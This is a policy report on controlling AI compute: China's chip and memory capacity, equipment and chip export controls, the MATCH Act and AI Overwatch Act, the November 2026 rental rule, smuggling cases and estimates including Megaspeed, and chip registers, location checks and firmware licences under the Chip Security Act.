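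High-bandwidth memory (HBM) should become less scarce in China. Epoch AI uses forecasts in which CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, raises its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could then make chips with the combined computing power of about 1 million H100s in 2028, only about 1% of Nvidia's output. The figure rises to 12 to 18 million in 2030 under assumptions that Epoch AI calls optimistic.

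How much this matters depends on what the limit is for. A competitor with 1% to 4% of Nvidia's output looks weak if Washington wants to stay ahead of China. But if governments want to keep anyone from training a dangerous model, the absolute number matters, and 880,000 H100-equivalents are enough for eight clusters of 100,000. In the optimistic case, Huawei would make about as much computing power in 2030 alone as the world had accumulated by the start of 2026. A production limit without China might hold for a few years, but a lasting one would need inspectors in Chinese plants.

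### Do equipment controls delay China or spur it on?

The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. China's chipmakers therefore rely on older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and print a layer in several passes to get finer patterns. Epoch AI expects no Chinese substitute for the most advanced machines until after 2030 and thinks SMIC will not get beyond processes equivalent to 5 nanometres before then. Throughout this period, TSMC's leading process will fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's. David Dai of the broker Bernstein, quoted in Hindustan Times, says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools.

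Critics of the controls point to Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China, which Bernstein estimates rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Controls give these suppliers customers who might otherwise buy from abroad, and reduce the revenue that foreign toolmakers spend on research. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that further restrictions would speed up the development of competing Chinese technology. Dassen has an interest in this argument, since ASML would lose sales under those restrictions. The rise in market share also does not prove that controls caused it, because China's government wanted self-sufficiency in any case.

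Both sides may be right about different machines. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese tools for etching circuits and depositing thin layers already meet or nearly meet the standard for advanced chips, so an import ban could quickly shift orders to local makers. A ban would delay China for longer in lithography, where it is furthest behind. Partial controls have also encouraged stockpiling. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times, and by one estimate Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

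For later inspections of production, who supplies the machines matters as much as the delay. A Chinese fab that uses ASML machines depends on a foreign company for parts and updates, and that company knows roughly which machines the fab has. If Chinese toolmakers replace ASML, foreign governments lose the power to withhold parts and updates, along with much of their information about the fab's equipment.

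### The MATCH Act

This dispute came before the US Congress in April 2026 with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind, to any buyer in China. It would also impose strict licensing on equipment, spare parts and servicing for all facilities of five companies (SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory maker YMTC).

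The ban covers the whole country because it is hard to tell which DUV machines will be used to make AI chips. The same machine can print chips for cars or for AI, and a company can buy it for an older plant and then move it to an advanced one. Lawmakers cited such transfers as a reason to cover whole companies instead of single fabs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). With a ban on all sales, officials don't have to track each machine's use, but the ban also hurts ordinary manufacturers. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and Hindustan Times reports that it could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

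Servicing was the most contested part. American toolmakers may not service machines at advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines would stop working within a year without this servicing, but it also gives reasons to doubt this. The service engineers in China are mostly Chinese and could work for someone else, and local firms might supply some of the parts, such as the lasers that DUV machines consume. A servicing ban would also remove foreign companies' staff from the fabs, where they are a source of information about what the fabs are doing.

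The bill gives allied governments 150 days after enactment to adopt similar rules, with a possible 90-day extension. After that, the United States would apply its own restrictions to foreign machines that depend on American technology. The Dutch government called it unacceptable between partners for the US to restrict ASML in this way (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Its foreign minister said in November that he was working to stop the bill. China had already objected to the bill in July, when US lawmakers moved to attach it to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

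Eastland reported in *Business Standard* that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the MATCH Act in the final defence bill, along with two bills on finished chips. Negotiators had softened the servicing clause so that companies would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China, rather than being banned outright. Its effect would depend largely on how often officials granted permission. Congress had not yet published the final text or passed the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for more than half a century. If the bill became law in December, the allies' deadline would fall in May 2027, or in August with the full extension.

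## Licensing the sale and rental of AI chips

AI chips are easy to count while they are still in a few factories. Once a factory sells them, a government that wants to keep them from certain users has to know who the buyers are and who those buyers' customers are. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to restrict access by requiring licences for exports of AI chips to China. Its experience is the best available evidence of how much a sales licence depends on detection.

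### From the first controls to the H200 licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and their use in supercomputers, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS tightened and widened the controls a year later. Both rules set performance thresholds, and Nvidia responded with the H20, a slower chip that it could still sell to China. Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US government blocked the chip in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

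In August 2025 President Trump agreed to license the H20 and a similar AMD chip in return for 15% of the revenue, as Gan and Goldman (2025) report in *China says Nvidia violated anti-monopoly laws, significantly escalating trade tensions with US*. China then restricted imports of the H20.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a far broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows how well worldwide licensing would have worked.

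In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy on China, under which it had presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case decisions for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including Nvidia's H200. The exporter must keep to the cap of half of US sales, certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of the chips in every shipment.

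The laboratory test is a strong check on a chip's speed, which anyone who holds the chip can measure, but it can't show who will use the chip next year. Tang and Tran point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that Chinese buyers can redirect chips after import and hide the real users behind shell companies, and that China deliberately mixes civilian and military research. CNN found procurement records showing that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has military ties and has been on a US blacklist since 2001, bought four H200s for $250,000 in October 2026. The university had published the records on its own website, and they later disappeared.

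By 11 May 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these licences covered at least as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. But none of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 sales to China. Beijing also restricted imports. According to Tang and Tran, it reportedly approved some purchases only if the buyer also bought a minimum number of Chinese chips.

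Lawful shipments would also complicate enforcement, because an investigator who found an H200 in China would have to establish how that particular chip arrived.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The earlier controls applied mainly to chips that crossed a border, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a foreign data centre. BIS had advised that selling computing time fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

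An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends licensing to these rentals. Suppose, for example, that a server maker has an order for 2,000 H100s from a data centre company in Malaysia.

A server maker now needs a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because the US government sees a heightened risk of diversion there. If the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States, the server maker does not need this licence but must send BIS a monthly report of the products, quantities, destinations and users, according to the National Law Review (2026). The rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight.

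The server maker must then ask who will use the chips, wherever in the world the data centre is. It needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Beijing firm's Singapore subsidiary is included. The rule also covers companies that rent through a middleman. A customer from an unrestricted country also counts if it trains models for a Chinese company.

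A seller cannot avoid the "knows" condition by asking no questions, because the rule requires the server maker to obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, so an exporter cannot safely ship to a data centre that keeps its customers secret.

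The obligation continues after delivery. If the Malaysian company later rents capacity above the threshold to a Chinese firm, BIS treats the new use as a transfer that requires its own licence. WilmerHale points out that this rule binds operators who had no part in importing the chips and makes no exception for American companies' foreign data centres.

The main exemption from the rental control covers commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users of shops and social media. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Data centres that already served Chinese customers on a significant scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence to continue.

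The rule also tightens controls on sales by chip factories, which is how Huawei is thought to have obtained its TSMC dies. A factory now needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips to any destination unless the chips' designer has approved or authorised status under the rule.

BIS may lack the power to enforce all of this. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended export control law to cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the November rule.

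### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the two figures gives its TPP, and dividing the threshold by that TPP gives the number of chips:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's newer B200 counts for about two and a half H100s, so about 300 B200s would reach it. Even the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the threshold without a licence, because that would have counted as a small order.

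A cluster of this size is far too small to train the largest current models in a reasonable time, but it could eventually pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 750 H100s would need about 22 weeks to do so at their theoretical peak for 16-bit numbers, and might need a year or more at the lower speeds of real clusters.

Observers cannot reliably recognise such a cluster from outside. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 750 of them use about half a megawatt, or perhaps one megawatt with the rest of the servers and the cooling. Many ordinary commercial buildings use as much. At larger sites, observers cannot see how many chips each customer rents. A data centre with 20,000 H100s can lawfully rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a licence. Renting that company 7,000 would exceed the threshold more than ninefold, but the building, the power bill and the heat would be the same.

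Enforcement therefore depends on records and honest declarations. Cloud companies have records because they measure each customer's use to bill for it. Tang and Tran note that this can make rentals appear more traceable than shipped chips, and that a provider can cut off a customer at once. But they also cite reports that Chinese users have hidden their identity from cloud companies by using intermediaries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China is using computing power without some system of customer checks.

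A customer can also split its rentals to stay below a monitoring threshold. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted said that if a user could divide a sensitive job among ten clusters, the threshold would have to be about ten times lower to catch it. Cloud companies would then have to compare payments, identities and timing across many accounts, and most of the customers they watched would be lawful users such as researchers and start-ups.

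The November rule addresses part of this problem by adding up capacity across separate data centres that operate as a single pool. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. It would struggle to train one large model on them, though it could run thousands of copies of a trained one. If it found a way to connect the sites, each provider might see only its own tenth of the work.

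The exemption for recommender systems is hard to police for a similar reason. A shopping company can use the same chips to rank products and to train a language model, and only someone with access to the software or detailed usage logs could tell which the chips were being used for.

Despite these weaknesses, the rule has the same advantage as a register of large clusters. After the 90-day deadline, investigators need evidence only of who a data centre's customers are and how much they rent, unless the data centre claims the exemption. That evidence might come from a contract, a bank transfer or a former employee.

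### Prosecutions for smuggling

Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to a government statement quoted in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025, but other passages suggest that at least half of the total arrived there.

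In another case, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu admitted using his company, Hao Global, to smuggle H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*. Others in the smuggling network allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for a fake brand, "SANDKYAN", in an American warehouse. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of Hsu's chips as having reached China, far fewer than $160 million would buy.

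Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people over a scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Japan, Indonesia and Hong Kong.

Smugglers have also learned to pass inspections. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites an investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers before an inspection. An inspector checking serial numbers against a list would then find nothing missing. Nvidia's own checks may not be enough either. A $120 million order arranged by one broker was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted.

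### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Prosecutions reveal only part of the trade, so researchers have to estimate the rest. In *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. CNAS multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, using a range of values for both.

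Epoch AI later estimated the total smuggled to China up to the end of 2025 in two ways. One method starts from chips reported as diverted or missing, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000.

The other method starts from the market inside China, where selling smuggled chips is legal and dealers can advertise. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each normally selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer, which gave an estimate of about 700,000.

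Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that smugglers had supplied China with 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and about 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

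The agreement between the two methods is only partly reassuring because they are not independent. They use some of the same cases, and Epoch AI took much of its market model from CNAS. The first method also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI used a central value of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%. If investigators knew of 200,000 chips that had certainly reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2 million.

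China's customs data show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling. Culper Research gave a higher estimate in May 2026, claiming that Chinese users account for about 20% of Nvidia's chip sales through smuggling and intermediaries. Culper is a short seller, a firm that bets on falling share prices, so it had a financial interest in alarming Nvidia's investors.

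A detection rate of 25% would deter smugglers only if they stood to lose at least three times what they could gain. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. On chips worth $100 million, a smuggler might therefore gain $50 million to $100 million, so the punishment if caught would have to be equivalent to losing at least $150 million to $300 million. The threat of prison can deter people whom American courts can reach, but many of the middlemen live outside those courts' reach.

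### Megaspeed

The most prominent suspected case has not led to any charges. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, grew out of an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business. Within three years it became one of Asia's largest buyers of advanced American chips, according to CNN. A Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

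The missing 50,000 chips would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. They could have gone to China, or they could have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after detecting signs of possible diversion through its monitoring. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

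Nvidia's decision may not have stopped Megaspeed from getting chips. Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that Megaspeed kept buying them afterwards, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He also asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. A supplier's private list does not bind server makers or resellers, who may have the same chips.

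Commerce could have imposed a wider restriction earlier by adding Megaspeed to its Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to receive American goods and are usually refused one. Commerce added Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026, after reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had made Megaspeed notorious. Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that other agencies had wanted the company on the list for months, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*.

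Commerce also listed six linked companies. One was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

The standard for listing a company is much lower than the standard for convicting one. The notice cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Star's *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. McGuire questioned whether the listing covers chips made outside the United States, because the listing lacks a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods. BIS rejects this reading and says exporting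 any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

### Detected but not acted on

Investigators had suspicions about Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia considered the risk serious enough to stop selling to it in June 2025, 17 months before Commerce blacklisted the company. No one has publicly established where the missing chips went or who used the rest. Commerce does not need those facts to put a company on the Entity List, though proving a crime may require them. Commerce says it followed proper procedure but has not explained the delay.

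Commerce added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision. During that time, it did not list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, because the administration wanted to avoid tension with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*.

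BIS has also lacked money. Its enforcement budget fell in real terms even after its workload grew in 2022, according to CNAS (2025). Press reports had identified large Chinese users of overseas rentals, but these rentals were generally legal until November 2026.

Failing to act on detected smuggling weakens deterrence as much as failing to detect it. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling and act on only half of what they detect, a smuggler faces a 12.5% risk of punishment. To deter the smuggler, the loss from being punished would have to be seven times the gain from smuggling, instead of three times. Better chip tracking would not help with cases that officials already know about but do not pursue.

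### Should licences be looser or tighter?

Nvidia and AMD argue that broad restrictions encourage China to develop its own chips faster and shut American companies out of its market, according to a Politico report summarised in Stocktwits' *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Both companies would profit from more sales. According to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), supporters of the January policy on H200s say strict licence terms can protect security without giving up market share to Chinese competitors.

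Tang and Tran doubt that this is working. They find that H200 sales would ease China's shortage of computing power in the short term, while Beijing continues to push its companies towards Chinese chips. Those companies would then use American chips only until domestic supply grew.

Legal sales could also make smuggling less attractive. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, when the United States had blocked the H20. According to Epoch AI, black-market demand appeared to fall when the block ended. But the B200 was the most sought-after smuggled chip during those months, and BIS had never allowed its sale to China. Removing most of the smugglers' business might therefore require Washington to license the chips it most wants to withhold.

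The main proposal for tighter control is the AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. That version sets two performance thresholds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Above the lower one, exporters would need a licence, which Congress could block by joint resolution. Above the higher one, the bill would ban exports to China and other countries of concern. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, modelled the congressional review on the one for foreign arms sales.

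David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post that said it would limit the president's freedom to use chip exports strategically against China. Mast replied that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but that Mast himself advised against it. Darrell Issa, another Republican on the committee, worried that Congress would be a poor regulator and that its reviews could delay production.

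By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put a revised version into the annual defence bill, alongside the MATCH Act. Eastland reports that it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The revised version also restricts remote access from China, using language that the White House added, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If Congress passes the remote-access restriction, it could settle some of the doubts about BIS's authority over rentals.

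Closing the legal routes could also increase smuggling. Tang and Tran write that some Chinese companies could buy hardware instead if they lose access to foreign cloud services. The defence bill is also set to include the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or inventory monitoring.

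## Locating chips after sale and finding undeclared data centres

Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer chips at Megaspeed's sites than Megaspeed had imported. To settle such a case, an enforcement agency needs a record of where each chip should be and a way to check that it is still there. It also has to find data centres that nobody has reported, which is harder.

### Registers and audits

A chip register is similar to a government's car register. It lists each chip's identity, owner and location, and owners must report every sale, move and disposal. Seven of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a chip register.

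Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how governments could build such a record. They would first locate the chips, either through owners' declarations and inspections or by tracking new chips from the factory. They would then monitor the chips so that none could leave unnoticed. The simplest way is to send inspectors to count the chips and install security cameras. This needs no new technology, so governments could start at once, but the host country has to let the inspectors in.

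An audit shows where chips are on one day, so auditors who visit two of a company's sites a month apart may count the same chips twice. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare.

Auditors can rely on checking a sample of chips only if nobody can pass off one chip as another, and smugglers have already copied serial numbers. An electronic identity is harder to copy than a label. The chip holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed. An auditor can send the chip a random number and check the signed reply.

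### Measuring distance by delay

An authority can make the same check remotely and use the reply time to work out how far away the chip could be. A trusted server at a known place sends the random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

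No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go to the chip and back, so:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 150 × delay in milliseconds

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and a server in Singapore receives a reply from one of them after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server, so it is not in China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

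A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres, an area that includes Malaysia and much of China. The chip may have left Johor, or the message may have taken an indirect cable route or waited in a busy network. Because a reply can be delayed but cannot arrive sooner than the distance allows, the check can confirm that a chip is near its declared location but cannot prove that it has moved.

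The server also has to be close to the data centre. To show that a chip has not crossed a border 100 kilometres away, a server next to the data centre would need a reply within about 0.7 milliseconds. Ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time. The check works best where the forbidden country is far away, as in the Johor example.

Scher and Thiergart identify two practical advantages of location checks over inspections: nobody has to enter the building, and the owner may have to reveal only the chip's general location. Their main worry is that someone could extract a chip's private key and use it to make another device in an approved country answer as that chip. They expect chips will need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method.

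Some lawful chips will also fail to respond because they are broken, switched off or disconnected. Suppose that 5 million chips are abroad and 0.5% of them miss a monthly check for innocent reasons. The authorities would receive 25,000 false alarms a month, and would have to distinguish them from alarms caused by smuggled chips. They could reduce the number by giving owners time to repair faults, but this would also give smugglers more time.

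A chip can pass every location check while a forbidden customer uses it remotely. A Chinese company, for example, could rent the chips in Johor over the internet. To enforce the November 2026 rule on rentals, officials also need the cloud company's customer records.

### Operating licences built into chips

A location check may reveal that a chip has moved, but it does not stop the chip from working. A chip could also be built to run only while it holds a valid operating licence from a regulator. It would stop working when the licence expired unless its owner obtained another.

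In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie proposes updating a chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it, to disable the chip unless it has an unused licence. The regulator would sign each licence with its private key, and the chip would check the signature before accepting the licence. Each licence would allow a limited amount of use, after which the chip would need another. Because a licence is a small file, an operator could carry it into a data centre that has no internet connection.

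The chip needs three security features for this to work:

- It must refuse firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, or the owner could install a version without the licence check.
- It must refuse to go back to older firmware, which the manufacturer signed before the check existed.
- It needs protected memory that keeps its contents without power, so that it can remember which licences it has used.

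Petrie found public documents suggesting that Nvidia's H100 already has all three features, and estimated that existing chips that have them could support licences within a year.

Operating licences would let the authorities stop a smuggled chip without finding it, by refusing its next licence. They would still need to know which chips to refuse. They could require an audit or a location check before each renewal, so that a missing chip's licence would expire even if nobody discovered where the chip had gone.

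How long a licence should last depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. If 10,000 H100s went missing just after receiving three-month licences, their new owner could in principle complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, before the licences expired and the chips stopped working. One-month licences would prevent that run but not one of 10^25 FLOP, which would take about six days. Weekly licences would leave less time, but a fault in the licensing system could then stop lawful data centres within days.

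The design is still unproven against a determined attacker. Petrie acknowledged that someone with physical access to a chip might defeat the check unless manufacturers also changed the hardware. He thought such attacks might need expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those obstacles may stop a smuggler, but a state could afford the equipment and would have a strong reason to perfect the method. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that the security features existing chips use to run approved code in isolation may not withstand well-resourced states.

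A firmware update can add the licence check to chips that lawful customers already use, but the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install it. The regulator's private key would become extremely valuable, because anyone who stole it could issue valid licences. Foreign buyers might object because the government that controlled the key could switch off their data centres during a dispute. Three of the eight plans in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison nevertheless include such operating licences.

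### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has so far concentrated on locating chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* links the idea to the limited resources of BIS, which has struggled to track smugglers through supply chains across many countries. Republican and Democratic members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

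One of its supporters is Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois who was once a particle physicist and has designed chips. His early plan went further than the bill. Reuters reported that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. He said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

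In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the bill as an addition to the annual defence bill. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let the Commerce Department choose among several ways of checking exported AI chips:

- Auditors periodically inspect or count the chips at the approved site.
- A company headquartered in the United States, or another that Commerce considers reliable, periodically confirms that all the chips are accounted for. An American company must also keep secure control of the chips throughout.
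- A trusted server checks each chip's location by exchanging signals with it.
- Commerce approves another method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could require different methods in different regions. For example, it could accept an American cloud company's word for its own data centres but demand location checks from a little-known company in a country with a history of smuggling. This would direct most of the effort to the riskiest buyers, but people diverting chips could move to places with weaker checks.

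Huizenga's text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a feature that stops chips outside an approved area, or a location check that needs new hardware. It also doesn't cover chips inside the United States, although Hsu's smuggling network allegedly relabelled its chips in an American warehouse. Its main requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it wouldn't cover a chip already installed overseas until that chip moved again. Commerce could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

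The deadlines are longer than those in the original bill. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, notes that the 2025 version would have required the first security mechanisms within 180 days of enactment. The later versions allow a year. If the law took effect in December 2026 with the June timetable, the dates would be:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports on which mechanisms to use | July 2027 |
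| Commerce proposes rules | September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | December 2027 |
| Commerce reports on possible improvements | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the improvements | About December 2030 |

The reporting duty also became weaker between March and June. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, said the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a check fails to clear a chip. Under Huizenga's text, the rule "may include" one. Without that duty, a company could learn that a chip had stopped responding and not tell BIS. Both versions let Commerce decide whether to keep a central record of exported chips and their users. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because inspectors could later use it to verify an international treaty.

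BIS would have few people to follow up the results. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would create work for ten more employees and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. In the invented example of 25,000 alarms a month, each of the ten would have to handle 2,500 a month. They would need software or help from companies to dismiss most of the alarms.

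### Can Nvidia track its chips?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

But Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details privately with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. The claim therefore rests on Foster's memory of the conversation, and he wants the bill to pass.

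Other evidence supports his view of the technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on H100s. Trade associations want developers to validate the technology at global scale before the law takes effect. The Action Fund objects that the companies would first have to deploy it globally.

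Cost may not be a decisive objection to location checks. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that signal-based location checks were the cheapest method in the bill, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

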